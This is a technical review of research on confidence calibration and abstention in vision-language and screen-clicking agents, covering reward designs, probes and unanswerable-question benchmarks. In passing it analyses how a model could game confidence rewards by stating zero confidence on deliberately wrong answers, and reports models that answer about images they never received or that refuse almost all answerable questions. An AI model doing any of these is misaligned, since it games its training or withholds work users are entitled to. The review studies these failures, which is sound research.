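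**Unfamiliar input.** Under distribution shift, abstaining whenever a detector flags an image or question as unusual is too cautious. The text model that Kamath and colleagues used still answered 40% to 48% of the questions correctly in four of the five unfamiliar datasets. When Dancette and colleagues added detector scores to their selector's inputs, coverage at 1% risk rose only from 19.1% to 19.9% at best. Such a detector could also miss a shopping page with two swapped icons, because the page looks ordinary.

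A program can test whether a click depends on what an icon shows by blacking out the icon and running the model again. If the model still clicks there with the same confidence, the click didn't depend on the icon's appearance. Ordinary consistency checks would treat that stable answer as a good sign. The test can't prove a click wrong, though, because on most sites the icon is where the model expects it to be.

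In the test by Shi and colleagues, a second, cheaper model caught 61% of GPT-6.1's misses, compared with 17% when GPT-6.1 was asked again, though the second model also flagged more clicks overall. Using a second model to correct a click is harder than using it to detect a miss. On 600 ScreenSpot-Pro tasks, a plain vote among three models missed 12.3% of the targets, hardly better than the 12.7% missed with three attempts by GPT-6.1 alone. Adding a step that scored and compared the candidates lowered the miss rate to 9.3%. The shared mistakes reported in *ConClick* help explain why voting is weak.

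In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) check answers with a lighter, separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. They expect it not to share the first model's errors because it encodes images differently. Its plain matching score worked poorly, so they retrieve similar captioned images and compare the answer with those. This made the method better at rejecting wrong captions, but it could backfire on altered objects. The images most similar to a five-legged puma are probably of ordinary pumas, and their captions would support the wrong answer.

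On a web page, a program can check a proposed click by looking up the element under it. If the page's code names that element "Empty basket", the program can stop the click however confident the model is. This check doesn't depend on the pixels, so it doesn't repeat the model's visual mistake. It fails if the page's developer left the icon unlabelled or labelled it wrongly, and it isn't available when the agent receives only a video stream of a remote desktop. A robot could similarly weigh a pan to check whether it is empty.

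## Can a model be trained to report doubt about what it sees?

A model's stated confidence barely falls when an image gets worse, but developers can train it to behave differently by rewarding accurate confidence as well as right answers. This training greatly reduces calibration error on questions like those used in training. It is less clear that the trained confidence depends on what the model has seen. Most of the evidence comes from diagrams in maths problems, and very little comes from screens.

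### Why honest confidence pays

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same task, a program gives each reply a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded replies more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing and then claiming to be certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty taken from the Brier score:

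$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. A right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$, so the average reward is

$$p\bigl(1-(1-c)^2\bigr) - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it disappears when $c = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the shopping agent has a 55% chance of picking the correct basket, stating 0.55 gives an expected reward of 0.30, while stating 0.95 gives 0.14.

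The difference between $c$ and $y$ must be squared. If the reward subtracted the absolute difference instead, the model would do best by stating 1 whenever its chance of being right was above one half. The reward for a right answer is also needed, because with the penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues show that the logarithmic penalty, another standard choice, has this problem even when a right answer earns 1. An honest answer with a 55% chance of being right would average −0.14, while a deliberately wrong one stated with zero confidence would earn 0.

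The derivation doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to detect its misreadings, because $p$ is the chance of being right given what the model can tell apart. Suppose half of an agent's clicks have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 50% chance. If the agent can't tell which are which, it does best by stating 0.7 every time, for an average reward of 0.49. If it can tell, and states 0.9 or 0.5 accordingly, the average rises to 0.53. The reward favours finding signs of a misreading, but only slightly, and a model that finds none can still become perfectly calibrated.

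Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Compared with an ordinary model trained only for right answers, the model trained with the new reward had a much lower ECE (0.03, down from 0.37) and almost the same accuracy (62.1%, down from 63.0%). Ranking improved less, with the AUROC of stated confidence rising from 0.50 to 0.69. The average token probability of the ordinary model's answers already had an AUROC of 0.72. On six unfamiliar datasets, the new reward gave an ECE of 0.21, which was less than half that of the ordinary model but still large.

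The model also learned to write a short analysis of its doubts before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis, its confidence was still fairly well calibrated, with the ECE rising only to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis left its ECE at 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

### Rewarding a response to noise

The Brier reward does not refer to the image, so a model could learn to state low confidence on hard-sounding questions regardless of how well it can see the image. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*. They added increasing amounts of noise to the parts of images that held the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but the model's average confidence barely changed.

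Their confidence is internal, computed from token probabilities. At each of the $T$ positions in a reply, they take the $k$ most probable tokens and average their negative log-probabilities:

$$C = -\frac{1}{Tk}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{t,i}$$

If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very little, which makes $C$ large. A high $C$ thus means a confident model. (Du and colleagues write that a low value does, but for $k$ above 1 that contradicts both the formula and the way they use it.)

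For training, they selected 1,936 problems and made a noisy copy of each image, using the attention of a separate vision model to decide where the noise should go. The model answers both versions. With $C$ for the original and $C'$ for the noisy copy, the reward for confidence is

$$R_{\text{conf}} = \alpha \tanh\bigl(\beta\,(C - C')\bigr) + (2y-1)\,C_{\text{norm}}.$$

The first term rewards the model for being more confident on the original than on the noisy copy. The tanh function limits this reward, however wide the gap. The second term adds the rescaled confidence if the answer to the original is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong.

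Training made Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence drop more when images were damaged. On a set of competition maths problems, the average drop in $C$ grew from 0.32 to 1.39 under noise and from 0.24 to 1.13 when part of the image was covered. Du and colleagues report only these differences, so training may have lowered confidence on damaged images or raised it on clean ones. They updated the model only on its replies to clean images, which makes the second explanation quite plausible.

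The larger drop did not make the score much more useful. On clean images, the ECE fell only from 0.646 to 0.622. The AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.59 on clean images and stayed at 0.60 under noise. The trained model was right on about 26% of these problems, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must still have been close to 90%.

The form of the reward may be part of the problem. On average, the second term equals $(2p-1)\,C_{\text{norm}}$, which is linear in the confidence. If the answer has a 55% chance of being right, the highest possible confidence maximizes this term, and at 45% the lowest does. Unlike the Brier penalty, the term never makes an intermediate confidence the best choice. The first term also rewards a drop in confidence whether or not the noise has made the question harder, so a model could learn from it to recognise noise without learning when noise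 matters.

### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

*VL-Calibration*, by Xiao, Xu and Gan, trains a model to state two confidences. The model describes the relevant parts of the image, reasons about them and answers. It then rates the description and the reasoning separately from 0 to 10. A program rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1 and combines them with a harmonic mean:

$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

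Suppose the shopping agent assigns a confidence of 0.3 to its reading of the two icons and 0.9 to its reasoning. The harmonic mean is 0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.6. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, so sound reasoning can't make up for a doubtful reading. In training runs that differed only in this formula, the harmonic mean gave an ECE of 0.098, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary average and 0.121 for taking the lower score.

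The combined confidence gets a Brier penalty based on whether the answer is right. The visual confidence needs a target of its own, and nobody has labelled the descriptions as right or wrong. Xiao and colleagues estimate the target from two signs. The first is how much the model's token probabilities change when random masking hides 80% of the image, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is 0 if nothing changes. The second is the average token entropy $H$ of the description. A good description should depend on the image and leave the model in little doubt about its wording:

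$$S_{\text{vis}} = \log D_{\text{KL}} - \log H$$

Suppose a model describing the left icon gives the word "arrow" a probability of 0.9 and "cross" 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33. If masking the image lowers "arrow" to 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 and $S_{\text{vis}}$ is about 0.1. If "arrow" only falls to 0.85, the divergence is 0.01 and $S_{\text{vis}}$ is about −3.4. In the second case, the model would have written "arrow" almost regardless of the picture. Entropy alone can't distinguish the two cases because it is the same in both.

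The estimate can still be wrong, because a model may also depend heavily on the image when it mistakes the cross for an arrow. When Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge 1,500 image descriptions, the estimate separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.75. They also standardise $S_{\text{vis}}$ within each training batch, so an average description gets a target of 0.5 whether half the descriptions in the batch are correct or nearly all of them are. The visual confidence is therefore better read as a ranking than as a probability.

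A final step adjusts how much individual words count in training. When a reply does worse than the others for the same question, this step penalizes words in its description up to 10% more if their visual certainty is low and up to 10% less if it is high.

On thirteen benchmarks, mostly of maths and exam questions with pictures, the method lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B from 0.421 to 0.098. The table adds one component at a time:

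| Training of Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.52 | 0.421 |
| Brier reward, one confidence | 70.4% | 0.69 | 0.167 |
| Brier reward, two confidences | 70.1% | 0.68 | 0.164 |
| Plus a target for visual confidence | 71.5% | 0.75 | 0.121 |
| Plus adjusted blame for single words | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.098 |

The fall in ECE from 0.421 overstates what the visual part achieved. Nearly four fifths of the fall came from using the reward of Damani and colleagues with a single confidence. Better answers also explain part of it. The original model's average confidence was probably about 0.94, and if it had stayed there while accuracy rose to 72.7%, ECE would have fallen to about 0.21. Splitting the confidence in two had no effect by itself, but the target for visual confidence helped, most clearly in ranking, where the AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.75.

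In their reward, Xiao and colleagues weight the Brier penalty on the combined confidence twice as heavily as a right answer. Ignoring the visual term, an answer that has probability $p$ of being right and reports confidence $p$ earns $p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the guarantee that Damani and colleagues proved no longer holds. Accuracy rose in training, so the model doesn't seem to have exploited this, but it could become a problem on tasks where most answers are wrong.

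The best evidence that the model's confidence depends on the image comes from tests without it. On one set of maths problems, removing the image lowered the original model's average confidence from 0.93 to 0.70. The drop was from 0.94 to 0.53 after training with a single confidence score, and from 0.83 to 0.22 after training with *VL-Calibration*. However, a missing image is much easier to notice than a misread icon. Xiao and colleagues reviewed 1,000 answers by hand and found that invented or misperceived visual details were still the main cause of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.40.

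### Does the confidence follow the description?

A model that rates its own description of an image should rate a false description lower than a true one. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, argue that this hardly happens. They suspect that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of each difficulty, without checking what it saw in the particular case. To test this, they took Qwen3-VL and the version of it trained by *VL-Calibration*, and changed the text each had written before stating its confidence.

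The first test replaced the description and compared the model's probabilities for each confidence level from 0 to 10. The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1, and values up to 0.1 counted as no real change. After calibration training, the share of comparisons showing no real change rose from about 40% to 82–90% in the 4B model. It rose much less in the 8B model, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

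These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Another model wrote the replacement descriptions, with instructions to describe the image differently but consistently with what it shows, and to keep the same final answer. A good confidence score should not change when one true description replaces another. The comparison between the two models is also uneven. For the calibrated model, Yang and colleagues average the changes in its two confidences. If a new description shifts the visual confidence by 0.18 and leaves the reasoning confidence unchanged, as the design intends, the average is 0.09, which counts as no real change. The same 0.18 shift in the original model's single confidence would count as a change.

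They also ran this test on models trained with other methods, including a version of Damani and colleagues' reward. In those models, calibration training made confidence somewhat more responsive to the text. The claim that training makes the problem worse therefore applies to only one method.

The second test hid the written description and reasoning from the model when it stated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as the hidden share grew from none to 75%, then rose again when everything was hidden. Yang and colleagues used this test to define a trajectory-grounding score, TGS-self, which is the average confidence with the text visible minus the average confidence with the text hidden. "Trajectory" here means the text leading up to the stated confidence.

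A second score, TGS-pair, uses true and false versions of the text. Another model wrote a correct description and correct reasoning for each of about 18,000 questions. Yang and colleagues then introduced a single error into the description (a wrong colour or count, for instance), the reasoning or the answer. TGS-pair is the average confidence with the correct version minus that with the faulty one, averaged over the three kinds of error. The table gives both scores with 95% confidence intervals:

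| Model | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.043 (0.033 to 0.053) | 0.059 (0.052 to 0.066) |
| The same, calibrated | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.013) | 0.053 (0.045 to 0.063) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.079 (0.065 to 0.095) | 0.084 (0.076 to 0.091) |
| The same, calibrated | −0.018 (−0.029 to −0.005) | 0.065 (0.050 to 0.078) |

A perfectly calibrated model would have a TGS-self of zero even if it used its own text, although Yang and colleagues treat a score near zero as a sign that the model ignores it. If such a model is right 70% of the time, its average confidence is 0.7 when it takes the text into account. The average is also 0.7 without the text, provided the model is calibrated when it has only the image, the question and the answer, which all stayed visible in this test. The text could raise half of the individual confidence scores by 0.2 and lower the other half by 0.2 without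 changing TGS-self. The original models' positive scores may only mean that reading their own argument makes them more confident, which is no advantage in models that are already overconfident. Comparing the AUROC with and without the text would be more informative.

The TGS-pair result is harder to dismiss, because even the visual confidence in *VL-Calibration*, which is supposed to rate the description itself, responded only weakly to false details. The small effect is partly expected, since the final answer stays right when only the description or the reasoning contains an error, and a score for the answer need not fall much. Some errors were also hard to spot. A separate model that compared the two versions picked out the faulty description in only 76% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

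The effect is also small when the answer is wrong. The calibrated 8B model's confidence fell by an average of 0.065 across three kinds of error, so swapping a right answer for a wrong one lowered it by about 0.2 at most, unless errors in the description or reasoning raised confidence. A score meant to show whether an answer is right should fall further.

The third test measured how the model's confidence changed after it wrote a phrase that signals hesitation, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These phrases appeared in 22% of the original 4B model's replies and 57% of the calibrated model's. Yang and colleagues cut the text just before each phrase, and again at the end of the sentence containing it, and each time asked the model how confident it was in the same final answer. Confidence changed by 0.02 or less in 78% of cases for the original model and 49% for the calibrated one, and it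 did not consistently fall in either model. In one example, the original model wrote six such phrases, gave a wrong answer and stated a confidence of 9 out of 10.

Confidence shouldn't always fall after such a phrase, though. "Wait, let me recheck" may introduce a correction, after which the model has reason to be more confident. The phrases would be a fair test if replies containing them were wrong more often than others, but Yang and colleagues haven't shown that they are. The calibrated model's confidence also changed more often than the original's, which doesn't fit the claim that training removed the link between confidence and text.

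### Can a score be useful anyway?

A defender of these methods could reply that, to decide when to hold back, an agent only needs a confidence score that usually ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones, even if the score doesn't come from its written reasoning. Training succeeded by that standard, raising the 4B model's average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.76 on the ten benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used.

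Research on text-only models supports the idea that confidence can form without written reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence without writing any reasoning, and its scores still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones (AUROC 0.71). When they replaced the model's representation of a confident answer with an average one, its confidence dropped to the lowest level, so its confidence depended on the answer.

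Some of the confidence may form even earlier. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that the same model's hidden state just before it answers a multiple-choice question explains up to 39% of the variation in the confidence it later states. But that hidden state predicts whether the answer will be right with an AUROC of only 0.59.

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of confidence. Before a model reasons, it can only estimate its chance of solving the problem. Afterwards, it can estimate whether its particular answer is right. A score that mostly reflects the difficulty of the question helps an agent decide when to defer, because the agent should hold back more often on a 4K screenshot full of tiny icons than on a screen with a large "OK" button. Such a score can't help the agent choose between the two baskets, because both clicks belong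 to the same screen and instruction.

A score based on difficulty should also work less well on new kinds of question, and there is some evidence that it does. Yang and colleagues tested the calibrated models on two sets of more general questions about images, and found that training had made almost no difference to ranking. The AUROC started between 0.61 and 0.70 and changed by about 0.01 or less in all four comparisons. The ECE rose in the 4B model and fell in the 8B model. Because the large gain in ranking on maths and exam questions did not extend to these sets, a developer can't assume that it would extend to screenshots.

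One way to separate the two kinds of confidence is to draw several answers to the same question, so that difficulty is the same for all of them, and check whether the right answers get higher scores than the wrong ones. Damani and colleagues did something similar with text by adding up the confidence their model gave to different answers to one question. When only one answer can be right, the total should be no more than 1. The totals were close to 1 on the kind of question used in training but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions, which means the model was still too confident in answers that contradicted each other.

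### Confidence in a click

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *HyperClick*, apply the Brier penalty to clicks on a screen. Their model writes a position and a confidence, and it earns one reward for hitting the target and another for accurate confidence. The target for the confidence isn't simply 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. It is 1 at the centre of the element, falls towards the edges and is 0 everywhere outside:

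$$g = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x-x_0)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y-y_0)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right) \text{ inside the element}, \qquad g = 0 \text{ outside}$$

Here $(x, y)$ is the click, $(x_0, y_0)$ is the centre of the element, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are a quarter of its width and height. The reward for confidence is $1 - (c - g)^2$. For the 23-pixel basket icon, the target is 1 for a click in the middle, 0.69 for one 5 pixels to the side and 0.16 for one 11 pixels to the side, just inside the edge. A click on the other basket has a target of 0.

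This target combines the chance of a hit with the hit's precision. A click near the end of a long text field works as well as one in the middle, but the model is trained to give it low confidence. A model that has learned this target well will therefore report confidence below its chance of a hit, so the number can't be read as the probability of a hit. Zhang and colleagues also tried a plain target of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 47.7%, about eight tasks fewer than the graded target's 48.2%. They don't compare the quality of the confidence scores under the two targets, which the graded target was meant to improve.

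To test the confidence, they measured accuracy among clicks whose stated confidence passed a threshold. All figures are for ScreenSpot-Pro:

| Model | All clicks | 0.5 or more | 0.75 or more | 0.9 or more | 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperClick-3B | 41.3% | 70.6% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| HyperClick-7B | 48.2% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 71.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 24.9% | 24.9% | 24.8% | 24.7% |
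| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.2% | 37.6% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 40.4% |

A confidence threshold removed many of HyperClick's wrong clicks but made almost no difference for the two models without this training. This is good evidence that training can make stated confidence informative in tasks on screens, where it is usually one of the weakest signals.

Zhang and colleagues call the confidence well calibrated, but these numbers don't support that. Of the 7B model's clicks with a confidence of 0.95 or more, 21% were wrong. Fewer than 5% should have been wrong, because honest confidence under this reward should be lower than the chance of a hit. The results also leave out coverage, the share of tasks on which the model would act. Even if every correct click passed the 0.95 threshold, the 7B model would act on only 61% of the tasks, and the real share could be far smaller.

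It is also unclear how much the confidence reward contributed to accuracy. HyperClick-7B started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has a published score of 26.8%. Zhang and colleagues report 47.5% after training with only a reward for output format, and 48.2% with all three rewards. The format reward doesn't depend on where the click lands, so it is hard to see how it could add 20 points. Either something else in the setup changed or the description of this experiment is wrong. Either way, the confidence reward accounts for very little of the gain.

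In one demonstration, they wrote chosen coordinates into the model's reply and let it continue with a confidence for that position. In the screenshots they show, confidence was high on the target and close to zero elsewhere, so it did depend on the answer, which bears on the objection of Yang and colleagues. A few chosen screenshots can't show how often this holds, and telling a button from an empty part of the page is much easier than telling two baskets apart. But a developer could test lookalikes the same way, writing in the position of each basket in turn. If both got a confidence of 0.9, the score would reflect how plausible a basket icon is for the instruction, and it would not stop the agent from emptying the basket.

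## Do models decline when the image does not contain the answer?

A model should decline to answer when the image doesn't show what the question asks about, because any answer would be a guess. Models rarely do so unprompted. They decline far more often when the prompt mentions that option or when training rewards it, but they then also decline many questions they could have answered. Several research groups conclude that models detect that the evidence is missing but answer anyway. Their experiments do show a usable signal of missing evidence inside the models, but it may be specific to particular kinds of question.

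The problem goes back to VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took, each with a question they wanted answered. Someone who can't see the picture can't tell that the label is out of frame or the room is too dark. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 38% of the questions have no reliable answer because of blur, darkness or an obstruction. A model that declined to answer could prompt the person to take another photograph. People don't always agree on which questions are unanswerable. For its unanswerable training examples, *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) accepted VizWiz questions that at least seven of ten annotators had called unanswerable.

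### Asked for an answer, or asked whether there is one

He and Chen built the VAD-R benchmark from ordinary, unedited photographs. Half of its 300 test questions cannot be answered from the image, mostly because the relevant detail is too small or hidden. They tested 11 models in two modes. In direct mode, the model received only the image and the question. In judgement mode, they added a sentence to ask whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, yes or no.

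| Model | Unanswerable, declined in direct mode | Unanswerable, flagged in judgement mode | Answerable, accepted in judgement mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 8 open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Average of 3 closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

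The contrast is largest for counting, where GPT-5.4-mini declined one of the 63 unanswerable questions in direct mode and flagged all 63 in judgement mode.

In judgement mode, a model can flag most unanswerable questions simply by rejecting most questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged nearly every unanswerable question, but it also rejected 62% of the answerable ones, so its rejections are weak evidence that a question is unanswerable. GPT-5.4-mini got about 90% right on both kinds, which is much better evidence that it can tell them apart. In direct mode, by contrast, the open models never declined an answerable question, and they seem to refuse only when the answer is very obviously missing from the image.

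He and Chen's selection of questions probably widens the gap between the two modes. A Qwen model generated the questions, and 4,066 supposedly unanswerable ones remained after a filter for telltale wording. Qwen3.6-27B then checked each against its image, and He and Chen kept only the 926 that it confirmed as unanswerable with a score of at least 0.8. VAD-R therefore leaves out unanswerable questions that this model fails to identify when prompted to judge them. Qwen3.6-27B was also one of the models tested, and had the highest overall accuracy in judgement mode. A human reviewer confirmed 93 of 100 sampled annotations, so the labels are mostly sound. The three closed models tested are their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, and a leading model may behave differently.

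### What caution costs

Madhusudhan and colleagues found the same reluctance in larger models on their benchmark of doctored images and documents. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined the unanswerable questions, and how accurate it was on the answerable ones. The picture questions come from MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions.

| Set-up | Pictures, declined | Pictures, accuracy | Documents, declined | Documents, accuracy |
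|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.2% | 60.7% | 17.0% | 67.3% |
| Prompt with consequences for wrong answers | 41.7% | 59.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| Prompt to assess the evidence first | 62.8% | 64.3% | 82.8% | 46.4% |
| Second copy checks the answer | 82.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% | 46.2% |

Adding the checker led to the most refusals and greatly reduced accuracy. On the pictures, the system declined about half of the answerable questions. It got about 76% of the answerable questions it did answer right, compared with 61% for the single model, so its refusals weren't random.

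A better prompt achieved much of this with less loss of accuracy. Madhusudhan and colleagues told the model to work out which evidence was present and which was missing before deciding whether to answer. On the pictures, it then declined most of the unanswerable questions with no loss of accuracy. On the documents, the same prompt lowered accuracy as much as the checker did, and the warning about consequences gave a better trade-off between refusals and accuracy. Letting the two copies argue for up to three rounds didn't help. The checker had a smaller effect with GPT-5, raising refusals on the pictures from 4.9% to 61.7% and lowering accuracy from 68.3% to 53.6%.

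Weaker models can refuse too often when given a cautious prompt. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA 1.6, an older open model, on UNK-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option. Instructing the model to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised its refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 33% to 94%, but cut its accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 6.1%.

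In an even more extreme case, Wu and colleagues gave detailed instructions about when to abstain to a system that explores a simulated home and answers questions about it. The system declined 99.5% of the unanswerable questions, but only 49.9% of its refusals were correct. Because the test set had 184 answerable and 184 unanswerable questions, these figures imply that the system also declined every answerable question.

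### Gaps that look like gaps

Madhusudhan and colleagues made questions unanswerable in several ways and compared how often Sonnet 4.5 identified them as unanswerable. This comparison used the prompt with consequences and step-by-step reasoning.

| What they changed | Share declined |
|---|---|
| **Pictures** | |
| Rewrote the question to ask for something the image can't show | 78.5% |
| Reworded the question so that several answers are defensible | 45.8% |
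| Blurred, darkened or partly blocked the image | 43.3% |
| Masked or cropped away parts of the image | 26.2% |
| **Documents** | |
| Hid pages or other evidence | 86.4% |
| Altered or erased figures, or merged table columns | 71.4% |
| Added false table rows or asked about a period not covered | 64.8% |
| Added a note contradicting the content | 37.6% |

The model detected missing evidence more often than damaged or contradictory evidence in the documents, but least often of the three in the pictures. Madhusudhan and colleagues attribute both results to how visible the gap is in the input. A hidden page leaves an obvious gap, whereas a cropped chart still looks like a chart and the unchanged question still seems answerable, so the model answers from what is left. Heavy blur or darkness over a whole image is a visible sign of damage, which may be why the model detected it slightly more often.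 Several of the categories contain only 50 to 85 questions, so the ranking of the middling figures could easily change.

A more charitable explanation of the low figure for contradictory notes is that the original, correct evidence was still in the document, so the model could answer from it. A person who found a stray note contradicting a table might reasonably trust the table. Counting every such answer as a failure seems too harsh, though an assistant should probably mention the conflict.

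A pop-up that covers the two basket icons leaves an obvious gap in what a computer-use agent can see. The gap is hard to notice when the screenshot has been shrunk until the arrow is no longer visible, because the image still looks like a complete shopping page.

### No image at all

In the most extreme case, the model receives no image at all. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories, including medical and technical ones, and kept the wording. All the frontier models it tested frequently answered as though they had seen an image, and in some conditions most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time. The same thing can happen after a failed upload. Ordinary software can check whether a request contains an image, so fixing this case doesn't require a better model.

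Models can answer surprisingly well without an image. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.1 scored higher when nobody mentioned that the image was missing than when it was told to guess. This fits the idea that the model infers a likely image from the wording of the question and then answers about that image.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests how training could produce this behaviour. Training data never contain missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns what to do with one. Many questions also have a likely answer that doesn't depend on the picture. Across ten domains, at least one of five API models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. A model that ignored the image and gave the most likely answer could therefore do nearly as well in training as one that used it, and more data of the same kind would not widen the gap.

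This argument is strongest for subjects in which the image hardly matters. Seeing the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across the ten domains, and where the gain is 77 points, training would heavily penalize ignoring the image. The 46% also counts a question if any of the five models got it right, so the figure for a single model is probably lower.

This explanation also predicts what kind of image the model will imagine. Pictures are usually collected because they show something noteworthy, so the imagined picture should tend to contain a notable finding. If the same holds for screens, a model told to click "Save" would expect a page with a "Save" button.

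Detecting that a model has answered without using the image is harder when an image is present. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's replies with and without the image, labels those that appear not to depend on it, and tests whether a probe can recover the label from hidden states. The label is only a proxy, because a model that calls a banana yellow with or without the photograph may still have used the photograph when it was there.

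### What a probe finds

He and Chen went looking for a sign of unanswerability inside the model. They recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and averaged it separately over answerable questions ($\mu_A$) and unanswerable ones ($\mu_U$). The difference between the averages gives a direction, and the position of a new question along it gives a score:

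$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_U}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_U \rVert}, \qquad z(x) = \frac{(h(x) - c)^{\top}\,\hat d}{\sigma}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state for the question, $c$ is the midpoint between the two averages, and $\sigma$ puts the score on a standard scale. A positive score means the question resembles the answerable ones.

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this score separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.92 in judgement mode. The same direction from judgement mode still reached 0.90 when the model received only the plain question. For the 7B version, both figures were about 0.94. So the hidden state contains much the same information whether or not the prompt asks for a judgement. Probes of similar design can also detect wrong clicks. Disagreement among ten sampled answers was a much weaker sign of an unanswerable question, with an AUROC of about 0.69 for both models.

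He and Chen then trained the models to act on the signal, with a method they call Rep2Act. Before reasoning or answering, the model has to write one letter, A for answerable or U for unanswerable. Two estimates decide which. One comes from a small classifier that reads the later layers' hidden states ($P^H$), and the other from the model's own probabilities for the two letters ($P^V$):

$$P(A) = \alpha\,P^H(A) + (1-\alpha)\,P^V(A)$$

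If $P(A)$ is at least 0.5, the program inserts an A; otherwise it inserts a U. The model then writes its reasoning and its answer or refusal after that letter. One part of the training penalises the model unless it scores the right letter above the wrong one by a set margin. Because the model might otherwise write U and then answer anyway, another part makes the correct reply more probable after the right letter than after the wrong one.

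After training, the share of VAD-R questions that the models correctly chose to answer or decline rose from 57% to 86% for the 3B model and from 59% to 89% for the 7B model. This measure counts any attempt at an answerable question as correct, even if the answer is wrong. The trained 3B model declined 86% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 87% of the answerable ones. Scores on three general tests of visual ability fell by less than one point.

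Without any retraining of the 7B model, a simple classifier on the model's scores for its first word told answerable from unanswerable questions 87% of the time, compared with 88% for Rep2Act. Explaining a refusal is harder. When He and Chen used that classifier with the 3B model and made the model begin its refusals with a fixed phrase, 81% of its decisions about whether to answer were right, but only 26% of its replies also had the right answer or the right reason for declining. A blind photographer needs the reason because a photo that is "too dark" has to be retaken differently from one where the object is "out of frame".

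The hidden-state classifier also shows that good ranking doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. Used alone, it had an AUROC of 0.92 for the 7B model, but only 63% of its decisions were correct because 0.5 was the wrong threshold.

### Is the signal about seeing?

A probe picks up anything that distinguishes two sets of questions, including their wording. He and Chen tested older benchmarks for this by training probes on only the text or only the image. On MM-UPD, a text-only probe identified unanswerable questions 90% of the time. On the table problems in another benchmark, TUBench, an image-only probe did so 99.7% of the time, because the benchmark's makers had created the unanswerable versions by blanking out cells.

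Not every such result is a flaw in the benchmark. In one part of MM-UPD, the answer options don't fit the question. For example, a question about colour might offer four numbers. A model can notice this from the text alone, so a high score on that part doesn't measure perception.

On VAD-R, the same checks stayed near chance, at 48% for both text and images, so the large gap between the two modes can't come from obvious cues in the wording. The checks could have missed weaker cues, because He and Chen trained the check probes on parts of the 300-question test set but trained the answerability probe on 1,226 questions. Training a text-only probe on the same 1,226 questions would be a fairer comparison.

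Even with no shortcut in the text or the image, the signal might represent something narrower than "the answer isn't visible". Most unanswerable questions in VAD-R concern tiny or hidden details, so a probe could learn to recognise questions of that kind, which are hard even when an answer exists.

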